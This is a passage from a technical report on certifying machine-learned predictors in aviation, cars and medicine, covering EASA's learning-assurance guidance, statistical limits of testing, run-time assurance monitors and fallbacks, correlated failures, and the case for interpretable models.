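The team used this description and the existing standards to write the system's operational domain as a table of permitted and excluded conditions. Permitted conditions include altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and airspeeds up to 600 knots. The crew may not use the system in excluded conditions, such as adverse weather.

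The team then listed the system's functions to find which involve learning. Conventional equipment locates the other aircraft and displays the advice. One network chooses the vertical manoeuvre and another the horizontal one. Because the networks learn from different data, each needs its own validity range.

To get the range for the vertical network, the team identified which of the system's conditions matter to it. Latitude and longitude don't, because a vertical conflict is the same anywhere. Altitude matters only as the difference between the two aircraft. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so two can approach each other at up to 10,000 feet per minute. With a 60-second look-ahead, the network therefore has to handle altitude differences of up to 10,000 feet.

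| Condition | Whole system | Vertical network | Consequence for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Any latitude and longitude | Left out | None |
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Difference of up to 10,000 ft, above or below | Enough samples at all differences |
| Flight rules | Instrument or visual | Instrument or visual | Encounters of both kinds, because pilots behave differently |
| Type of aircraft | Aeroplanes | Aeroplanes | No helicopters |
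| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 seconds | Pilots respond at once |

Werner and colleagues stopped before collecting any data. They expect developers to combine flight measurements with simulations of encounters that are too rare or too dangerous to record. EASA also requires a distribution for each condition, but the team could specify one only for conditions with a single fixed value and left the others until data are available. The result specifies which encounters the data must include but not how common each should be, so it covers completeness much better than representativeness.

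The reaction time of zero comes from earlier research on these networks, but no real pilot responds instantly. When two aircraft approach each other vertically at 10,000 feet per minute, they lose about 167 feet of separation every second. A pilot who takes five seconds to respond loses more than 800 feet, so a network trained on instant responses may give its advice too late. EASA's procedure did not stop the team from making this assumption, but it did require them to write it down, where a reviewer can challenge it.

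Like the nuclear engineers' box, the table can include untested combinations of conditions, because it cannot show a limit on one condition that depends on the value of another. EASA's guidance allows limits of this kind.

### Measuring whether the data are good enough

EASA suggests that a developer check completeness by dividing the validity range into small cells and counting the examples in each. This covers all the inputs at once, unlike the nuclear reviewers' plots, which showed two at a time. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs. The vertical network's range has six quantities that vary during an encounter, such as the altitude difference and each aircraft's vertical speed. Dividing each into ten intervals gives a million cells, and ten examples per cell would require 10 million encounters, which a simulator could produce but test pilots could not. The developer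 also has to choose the cell size, and she will not see gaps smaller than a cell.

EASA managed a two-year, EU-funded research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to find better, concrete ways to comply with learning assurance, including ways to measure completeness, representativeness and generalisation. EASA named the project's members as Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

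The project identified several methods for examining data. One compresses data with many inputs into two or three dimensions, so that a person can check a plot for empty areas and clusters, but the compression can hide a gap, just as a plot of two inputs can. Another is used to find regions where the data are so complex that the developer probably has too few examples. A third measures how similar two data sets are, such as the training set and the test set. Even a perfect match would not show that either set resembles the conditions in service, because both may come from the same unrepresentative source.

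According to EASA's concept paper, the project concluded that developers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually a lot of expert work and judgement. A major difficulty is that developers rarely have reliable information about how often each condition occurs in service. An expert can use the methods to find where to look, but she still has to decide how much data is enough.

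Experts can also disagree about the range itself. MLEAP wrote its own validity range for a collision-avoidance network comparable to DLR's horizontal one. The range listed only six quantities, and Werner and colleagues criticised it for omitting the aircraft's type and turning ability. Without a limit on type, a developer could include helicopters in the data, although they fly differently. MLEAP also set wider limits, covering up to 101 seconds ahead and distances of up to 185,318 feet, compared with DLR's 60 seconds and 122,000 feet. Data that are complete for DLR's range would be incomplete for MLEAP's, so the value of a completeness claim depends on how well the range was chosen.

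Generalisation is difficult to establish for a different reason. EASA wants a numerical bound on the gap between a network's error during development and its error in use. One well-known bound depends on the number of training examples, *N*, and on *d*, a measure of how complex a pattern the network can fit:

gap < √[(*d* × ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

Here *δ* is the probability that an unlucky sample makes the bound false. The bound gets tighter with more data and looser with a more complex network.

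A network that sorts inputs into two classes might have a *d* of 17,000, which is modest for a neural network. If it has 544,000 training examples, as the braking-distance network did, and *δ* is 5%, the formula guarantees only that the error rate in use will be within 36 percentage points of the rate in training. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 point would take about 2 billion examples, and a gap of at most 1 in 10,000 would take almost 40 trillion. EASA accepts that for large networks such bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data, though it hopes for better ones.

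In the meantime, a developer can use the test set to bound the network's failure rate, however complex the network is. If it handles 30,000 independent test cases without a failure, she can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Nuclear reviewers use the same kind of evidence, and EASA notes that it requires a large test set. The test cases must also be representative of those in service, so testing on held-out data cannot replace the work of establishing representativeness. MLEAP found that this work still depends heavily on judgement.

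### What developers must comply with

Europe has no binding rules yet for learned predictors in aircraft. EASA can approve individual systems under special conditions based on its concept paper, while it and the industry work on more permanent documents.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Published guidance |
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA has still to respond |
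| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Not yet published |
| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Planned for 31 December 2026 | Draft |

NPA 2025-07 contains general requirements for systems at Levels 1 and 2. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA intends that proposal to adapt the requirements to each area of aviation. As of 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* listed it as still to come. EASA (2026) announced that its proposed Issue 3 extends the agency's guidance to Level 3, where a system may operate with no person present, and to predictors that learn by trial and error.

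The industry standard has taken longer than planned. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on machine learning since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from a meeting in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The draft had just gone out for comment, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. But the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due by the end of 2026, with a document on example uses due in June 2027.

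The EU AI Act (2024), a general law on artificial intelligence, also requires developers to declare what their systems can do. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers, usually the developers, must declare the level of accuracy and how they measured it. Under Article 13, their instructions must state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. These duties come close to requiring a declared validity range and a measured error, but the Act does not set a minimum accuracy or require a safety margin.

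These duties reach aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write rules for AI used as a safety component. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 to meet those requirements in the areas Article 108 covers, and wants to be able to extend the rules to the rest of aviation later.

The EU has meanwhile postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Aircraft manufacturers won't know when equivalent duties apply to them until EASA issues its own rules.

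### Whether a good process predicts good performance

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products and plans to write general standards later. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace over a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude. Collins and the FAA chose this function because a poor suggestion does little harm and the pilot makes the decision. Collins submitted the network's intended range, data, training procedure and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, and his co-authors work for two helicopter manufacturers, so all three have an interest in a workable route to approval.

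The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how developers work and pays too little attention to the predictor they deliver. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report, it wants evidence of six characteristics:

1. How closely the outputs match the data.
2. How the predictor behaves inside and outside its range.
3. How large its error on new cases will be.
4. How confident the developer can be in the outputs.
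5. How much the outputs change when an input changes slightly.
6. Whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Only the last of these concerns the data rather than the finished predictor. Its inclusion suggests that the FAA, too, considers test results insufficient when nobody knows what the tests covered.

The case for learning assurance is therefore stronger for data than for training. Interpreting a test result requires evidence about the data. Evidence about training usually adds less, because 30,000 representative test cases without a failure support the same bound whether the developer trained the network carefully or guessed its weights. The nuclear reviewers reasoned the same way about guessed formulas.

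Training records become important when a developer has tried many versions. Suppose a network's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. It has about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 test cases without a failure. If the developer trains 20 such networks and tests each one on a fresh set of cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A regulator who sees only the successful test would be far too confident in the result, even though no test data was reused. The regulator also needs to know how many networks the developer tried, which only records of the process can show.

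Direct evidence that learning assurance leads to better predictors is lacking. Werner and colleagues checked their framework against 11 requirements from EASA's objectives and judged that it met eight completely and three partially. They did not compare the errors of networks trained with and without the framework, so their check shows that a developer can produce the documents, but not that the resulting network will fail less often. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026 on work that ended in September 2024, evaluated existing methods for verifying learned systems. It still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

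Process evidence would be most valuable where the required failure rate is too low to test. To show a rate of one in a billion, a developer would need about 3 billion test cases without a failure. For conventional software in the most critical functions, regulators rely on traced requirements and a disciplined process, but they are not yet willing to do the same for learned predictors. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure would be worst, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A and B. The first edition of ED-324 will also cover only C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the higher levels. So for now, regulators are prepared to accept learning assurance only where tests can supply much of the evidence.

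## The view that a backup must carry the safety case

Because regulators will not yet accept learned components in the most critical functions, some engineers propose pairing the predictor with a simpler system that limits the harm from its failures. They would no longer try to prove that the predictor almost never fails. The safety case would then rest mainly on the simpler system, which engineers can certify by conventional means. The argument for this design begins with a limit on testing that applies to any black box, learned or not.

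### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a predictor fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, a tester finds the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this rule of three, showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour of operation, a single copy would need about 340,000 years to complete them. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

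Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

The target is not excessive. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that a rate of one failure per billion hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft carries many critical systems. These figures imply that the fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, so it would need some 900 years to complete the test.

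They also considered how confident a tester should be. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To give it an even chance of running a billion more, she would first have to see it run for a billion hours without a failure.

The rule depends on the number of trials, so a developer can sometimes test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers who could run ten inputs a second would need about 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and 1.3 years for one that receives one a day. A flight-control computer already receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate would save no time. Testing the braking-distance network could save a lot of time, because its developer can compare it with the reference model on as many simulated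 landings as her computers can run. But the resulting bound would cover only disagreement with the reference model, not errors in that model or an unrealistic choice of landings.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but recognises that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

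Both 1993 papers were about conventional software, so their argument also applies to a backup, which usually contains software that nobody can test for 3 billion hours either. Supporters therefore have to argue that a simple program can be trusted on other grounds, because a developer can trace every line to a requirement and perhaps prove certain properties of its design. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that simplicity helps. They thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they believed no such problem yet existed.

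### Prior evidence in place of test hours

One reply is that testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how the developer designed it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires testers to state how likely they consider every possible failure rate. They seldom know that much, and the details they make up can determine the answer when the test produces no failures.

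*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The tester states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10 billion hours". Many complete sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the method reports the most pessimistic conclusion that any of them gives after the test.

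When a test produces no failures, their theorem leads to a simple approximation. Let *p* be the rate the developer wants to claim, *ε* the stricter rate she designed for, and *θ* her prior confidence that she achieved *ε*. To be 95% confident in *p*, she needs about

*n* = ln[19 × (1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

failure-free hours. The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. For a claim of one failure in a billion hours and a design goal ten times stricter, the formula gives the following.

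| Prior confidence in the design goal | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |
| 95% | None |

Prior evidence substantially reduces the testing needed only if the developer was already almost sure. A developer who starts out 95% confident needs no tests, because 95% is the confidence she wanted to reach.

A developer would struggle to justify 95%. Littlewood and Strigini estimated that a development method that has succeeded in all *n* past projects will succeed again with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 95% would take 18 past products, all known to have met the target, and showing that even one of them had met it would take billions of hours of service. This also limits what learning assurance can contribute at the highest levels, because the method is new and has almost no record.

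Developers of conventional protection software may hope that it contains no faults, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out that hope for automated vehicles, because they rely on imperfect learned components to perform a complex task. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing the prior confidence instead from a simple safety subsystem that stops the vehicle. Such a subsystem might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it conventionally. In this version of the reply, most of the confidence comes from the backup, as the view requires.

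The reply is stronger for modest targets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that fairly high prior confidence could make it feasible to test a vehicle. For a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 hours, 90% prior confidence that the system meets a goal ten times stricter reduces the required testing from 30,000 hours to about 8,300.

### Looking for failures in a simulator

Another reply is that random testing wastes most of its trials on easy cases. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that concentrates testing on the conditions where failures are likely, and applies it to a runway detector from Xwing, which funded the work.

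They varied the glide slope of a landing approach, which is the angle at which the aircraft descends, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. For each combination, they generated an image with the flight simulator X-Plane and recorded whether the network missed the runway. They also needed an operational model, which describes how often each combination occurs in service. For this model, they assumed that glide slopes cluster around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a detection matters more as the aircraft gets closer.

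The search then repeated these steps:

1. Fit a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far. It predicts the outcome at untested combinations and estimates its own uncertainty.
2. Choose three new combinations: one where the surrogate is very uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one where it predicts a failure that is likely to occur in service.
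3. Run the detector on those three and add the results.

After 333 rounds, or 999 images, the detector had missed the runway 571 times. Because the search targeted failures, this proportion overstates the failure rate. To estimate the rate, the team applied the surrogate to a grid of 250,000 combinations and weighted each predicted failure by its frequency in the operational model, which gave 5.8 in 1,000. Random sampling from the same model would have produced only about six failures in 999 images, too few to show where the detector fails.

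The method was accurate on problems with known answers. On one problem the team built to resemble the detector's failures, the method's estimate was within 1% of the true value. Four simpler ways of choosing the same number of runs gave errors of 26 to 58%.

For the real detector, though, the estimate depends heavily on the operational model. Suppose the detector failed only on glide slopes more than 1.38 degrees from the usual 3. It would fail in about 4 in a million cases if glide slopes had a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, 5.8 in 1,000 at 0.5 degrees, and about 21 in 1,000 at 0.6 degrees. The same network could therefore pass or fail a limit of 1 in 10,000 depending on how much aircraft glide slopes vary. Moss and colleagues stress this dependence and recommend learning the operational model from recorded flights.

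The two accounts of the Xwing work report the same figure, 5.8 in 1,000, but describe different models and search lengths. Durand and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees and stopped after 33 rounds. The match could be a coincidence, or one of the descriptions may be wrong, and a certifier would need to know which. She would also need to ask what the figure measures, because each run tests one image, whereas the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to a whole approach, during which the camera takes many images.

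The estimate also depends on the simulator. A network may detect a runway in X-Plane's images and miss it in real ones, or the reverse. Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the safe test points and comparing the results with the simulator's. That can check the simulator only where pilots can fly safely, and many of the failures may lie elsewhere. The case study left out weather, time of day and differences between airports.

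In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) divide the range of conditions into regions and use a surrogate model to classify each as safe, unsafe or unknown, at a probability the user chooses. They then split the unknown regions and classify the resulting parts. A developer could use the safe regions to define a validity range. But this guarantee, too, holds only for the distribution of conditions that the user supplies.

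None of this is enough to show a failure rate of one in a billion. In the runway study, each cell of the grid covers about 0.012 degrees of glide slope and 14 metres of distance, and a cell near the most common conditions accounts for about 6 in 100,000 cases. If the predictor failed throughout that cell, those failures alone would exceed a one-in-a-billion limit by a factor of about 60,000, yet 999 images could easily include none of them.

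### How run-time assurance works

If testing can only show that failures are moderately rare, engineers can require less reliability from the predictor. Showing a rate of 1 failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 copies running at once could complete in under two weeks. A backup must then handle the remaining failures, an arrangement engineers call run-time assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The standards body ASTM International published a version for drones as standard F3269 in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021.

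The arrangement has four parts:

1. A monitor repeatedly compares the state of the aircraft or vehicle with a safety boundary.
2. A switch takes control away from the predictor when the state reaches the boundary.
3. A fallback brings the system back to a safe state, usually with less comfort or efficiency.
4. A recovery rule determines when the predictor may resume control. It typically requires the system to be well inside the boundary, so that control does not pass rapidly back and forth.

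The predictor may stay a black box, but the monitor, the switch and the fallback have to meet the full standard, so they must be simple enough for conventional certification.

Placing the boundary is the difficult part, because the fallback must still be able to succeed when it takes over. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle needs 40 metres to stop if its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor and switch together take 0.4 seconds, the vehicle covers another 8 metres before braking starts. A faulty predictor could also accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during that delay, which would raise the total to about 53 metres. With a boundary at 40 metres, the vehicle would then hit the obstacle, so the engineer has to set the boundary for the worst thing the predictor can do before the fallback takes over.

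This monitor needs only the vehicle's speed, the distance to the obstacle and a braking formula, so it does not have to determine whether the predictor is right. A certifier can check all three, provided the vehicle can measure the distance without relying on the predictor. A monitor that has to recognise unfamiliar inputs may itself be a learned function, and how well such detectors work is a separate question.

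The runway detector's health monitor combines the two kinds of check. It tests whether the detected corners form a plausible runway, whether this is the expected runway, whether the estimated position has jumped, and whether the network's confidence is high enough. Conventional code can perform the geometric checks, and other equipment, such as satellite navigation, can provide a position to compare with the network's. The confidence check is weaker because the network supplies the number and may report high confidence when it is wrong.

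Measuring how often a monitor fails is hard. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a vehicle in which a monitor can approve the driving system's plan, reject it or switch to a fallback. The monitor can fail by letting a dangerous plan through or by intervening when the plan was safe. After an intervention, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If the car brakes and nothing goes wrong, the braking may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct the missing outcome in a simulation, so the measured failure rate depends on another model.

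Many logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who uses such data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A safety case that rests on a monitor therefore needs separate counts of missed dangers and false alarms.

### A collision-avoidance network with its table behind it

Collision avoidance for drones is an unusually clear example. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, also looks up its advice in large tables. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid of neural networks and the original tables.

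The developer divides the range of inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, into many small boxes. For each box, she tries to prove mathematically, without sampling, that the network's advice at every point agrees with advice the table gives in that box. If the proof succeeds, the aircraft may use the network there. If it fails, the developer keeps that part of the table on board. In flight, a conventional program finds the box that contains the current inputs and selects the network or the table.

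The benefit is lower memory use. Suppose the full table takes 2 gigabytes and the proof succeeds for 90% of it. The aircraft then has to store about 200 megabytes of the table plus the much smaller networks. If the proof succeeded nowhere, the aircraft would store the full table and lose only the memory saving.

This design avoids several weaknesses of run-time assurance. The monitor only looks up which box an input falls in, so it does not have to estimate whether the input is unusual. The fallback is the system that the network was meant to replace, so it cannot be worse than the existing standard. The developer decides in advance which part gives the advice, so switching causes no delay that could endanger the aircraft.

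Few other predictors could use the same design. It needs few inputs, so that boxes can cover the range, and a network small enough to verify. Durand and colleagues rejected such proofs for their runway detector because the available tools are slow and cannot handle networks of realistic size. The design also needs a trusted table or model to compare the network against, and none exists for recognising a runway in a photograph.

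Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product, not to the product in the real world. If the table contains poor advice, or a sensor reports the wrong distance to the other aircraft, the hybrid will give poor advice even though its proof is valid.

### When the predictor and the backup fail together

The appeal of a backup comes from multiplying two small probabilities. Suppose a predictor fails once in 10,000 hours, and its backup misses 1 in 100,000 of those failures. If the two are independent, both fail together at a rate of

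1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in a billion hours

The result changes greatly if even a few of the predictor's failures also defeat the backup.

| Share of predictor failures that also defeat the backup | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|
| None, beyond chance | 1 in 1 billion hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 500 million hours |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 10 million hours |
| 1% | About 1 in 1 million hours |
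| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 hours |

With an overlap of 1%, the combined failure rate is a thousand times higher than the product of the two separate rates. The backup's own quality then hardly matters, because the combined rate would still be 1 in a million even if the backup caught every other failure.

A predictor and its monitor can fail together, most obviously because they share a part. If both use the same camera, a dirty lens can cause errors in both. Littlewood and Strigini describe a subtler cause that applies even when the two systems share no parts and are built by separate teams. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one system fails, the input is more likely to be hard, and the other system is more likely to fail too.

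Fog could cause this. Suppose 1% of operating hours are foggy, and the predictor fails once in every 100 foggy hours but never in clear air. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000 hours. Suppose also that the backup misses 1 in 1,000 failures in fog and none in clear air, so testing it in randomly chosen weather would give a miss rate of 1 in 100,000. These are the same two rates as in the first calculation. But all the predictor's failures happen in fog, where the backup misses 1 in 1,000, so the combined failure rate is 1 in 10 million hours. That is a hundred times higher than expected, even though the predictor and backup fail independently within fog.

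A study by Knight and Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, supports the concern that a backup may fail along with the predictor. They tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. All the versions were attempts at the same task, so a backup that works on a different principle should share fewer failures with the predictor, though the experiment doesn't show how many fewer.

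A developer could try to measure how often the backup misses the predictor's failures. By the rule of three, she would have to see the backup catch 300 predictor failures in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1%. At one failure in 10,000 hours, this would take 3 million hours. To show a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, she would need 300,000 failures, which would take 3 billion hours. The original testing problem therefore remains, because she now has to test the claim that the predictor and the backup fail independently.

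Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for redundant software. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. The true rate could be once in 10 million hours, and a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure. The testers might then take that result as evidence of independence.

Targeted simulation can help more here than with the overall rate. The search of the runway detector produced 571 failures from 999 images, and a developer could feed such failures to the monitor to see how many it catches. The result would be only an estimate, because the failures are simulated and are not a random sample of those in service. It could still quickly reveal an overlap of 10% or even 1%, which is enough to disprove a claim of one in a billion.

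Beyond that, the developer has to argue from the design. A radar that measures distance directly does not depend on what a camera network has learned, and a table of collision advice does not contain the network's errors. Such reasons can justify confidence that overlap is small, but not a figure of 1 in 100,000.

### Bringing an automated vehicle to a stop

Road vehicles appear to have an advantage over aircraft because they can stop. Regulators call the fallback a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which an automated vehicle performs to reach a stable stop when it can no longer continue safely.

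UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond within about 10 seconds, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, the car may start this manoeuvre immediately. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which may have no driver, so they must reach a safe condition by themselves.

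The original UN rule limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130. At 130, a car travels about 360 metres while it waits 10 seconds for the driver, then about 160 metres more while it brakes for 9 seconds. It must stay in its lane and avoid the vehicles ahead for about 19 seconds after requesting help.

The fallback therefore needs much of the perception that may just have failed. A vehicle could carry a separate, simpler system for this purpose, such as a radar and a record of the lane's recent course. If the manoeuvre relies on the same learned perception, the overlap between predictor and backup could be far more than 1%. This dependence on perception makes the manoeuvre much harder to certify than the collision-avoidance table.

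### Where the fallback is missing or worse

A stop is not always safe, either, and the overall risk cannot fall below the risk of each fallback multiplied by how often the vehicle uses it. Suppose a vehicle's driving system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor catches every failure but also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. The vehicle makes 11 emergency stops in 10,000 hours, ten of them unnecessary. If 1 stop in 1,000 on a busy road leads to a serious collision, the stops cause about one such collision in 900,000 hours. That is much better than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, but the false alarms alone account for one collision in a million hours, so reducing the predictor's failure rate alone could not bring the total below that.

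A fallback can also be the wrong response to the situation that triggered it. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is a reasonable response to many collisions, but here the fallback acted on a mistaken perception and made the injury worse than if the taxi had stayed still.

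Aircraft have fewer options. A pilot who loses the runway detector during an approach can climb away and try again if there is enough fuel, but this isn't possible if the braking-distance estimate is lost after touchdown. The developer could provide a cruder formula with a much larger margin as a fallback, but it could not replace the predictor on a runway so short that landing is possible only with the more accurate estimate.

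In medicine the usual fallback is a clinician, who may be less accurate than the predictor. Suppose a predictor is wrong in 2% of cases and a monitor passes 10% of cases to a clinician who is wrong in 5% of cases. Whether this helps depends on which cases the monitor selects.

| Cases passed to the clinician | Predictor's error on them | Clinician's error on them | Error of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
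| Those the predictor finds hard | 11% | 5% | 1.4% |
| A random 10% | 2% | 5% | 2.3% |
| Those that both find hard | 11% | 15% | 2.4% |

In the first row, the predictor is wrong in 11% of the selected cases and only 1% of the others, so handing over the hard cases reduces the total error. In the second row, the monitor selects no better than chance, and the handover does harm. The third row has the same good monitor as the first, but the clinician struggles with the same cases as the predictor, and the patients would be better off without the fallback. A hospital could not detect this from the clinician's average error of 5%. It would have to measure her error on the cases the monitor sends her.

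A rule that every predictor must have a certified fallback would exclude some predictors that make people safer. The rule is easier to justify where engineers already have an adequate simple system, as in collision avoidance, and are adding a predictor for convenience or efficiency. Where the predictor can do something that no simpler system can, the backup can carry only part of the safety case, and the rest has to come from evidence about the predictor.

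## The view that an unexplained predictor should not be certified

When no backup can take over from a predictor, certification depends on evidence about the predictor itself, which so far has mostly been a record of its errors. The strictest view is that this record is not enough when lives are at stake, because a predictor can be accurate for reasons that no longer apply once people act on its outputs.

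### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the 1990s, US researchers compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler statistical formula.

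Another program learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they sent asthmatic patients straight to hospital, often to intensive care, and the extra treatment gave these patients a lower death rate than the others. The rule described the records correctly, and the network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they decided against using the network on patients because it might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

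Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up separate contributions from each input and from some pairs of inputs. A doctor can plot each contribution to see how it changes the predicted risk. The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time a doctor could see it and delete or redraw that part of the model. The model was also slightly more accurate than the black boxes they compared it with.

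Testing would have missed the problem. Suppose 11% of ordinary patients die, and 6% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A network that predicts a 6% risk for asthmatic patients matches the held-out records. If a hospital sends asthmatic patients home because of that prediction, 20% of them die. Records from a thousand more hospitals would not reveal the error if all of them also gave asthmatic patients intensive care.

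A defender of range and margin could reply that the hospital left the validity range, because the network had learned to predict deaths under the existing care and sending patients home changes that care. This is correct, but someone has to think of a condition before declaring it as a limit of the range. Here, the readable rule prompted the doctors to think of it.

### The case for readable models

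In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start. An interpretable model, in her sense, has a form restricted so that people can follow it or so that it obeys known facts about the subject. She rejects the common alternative of keeping the black box and fitting a second, simpler model to explain it.

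She objects that the second model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know whether a given case is among the other 10%. Even a close match can mislead. Suppose a predictor of re-arrest uses only age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. A second model could reproduce its outputs from race, and a judge would wrongly conclude that the predictor uses race.

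Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate, and calls it a myth for data with a modest number of meaningful inputs. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. She also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial predictor of re-arrest that US courts use and that needs more than 130 entries per person. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

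A user may also have relevant information that the predictor doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and allow for it.

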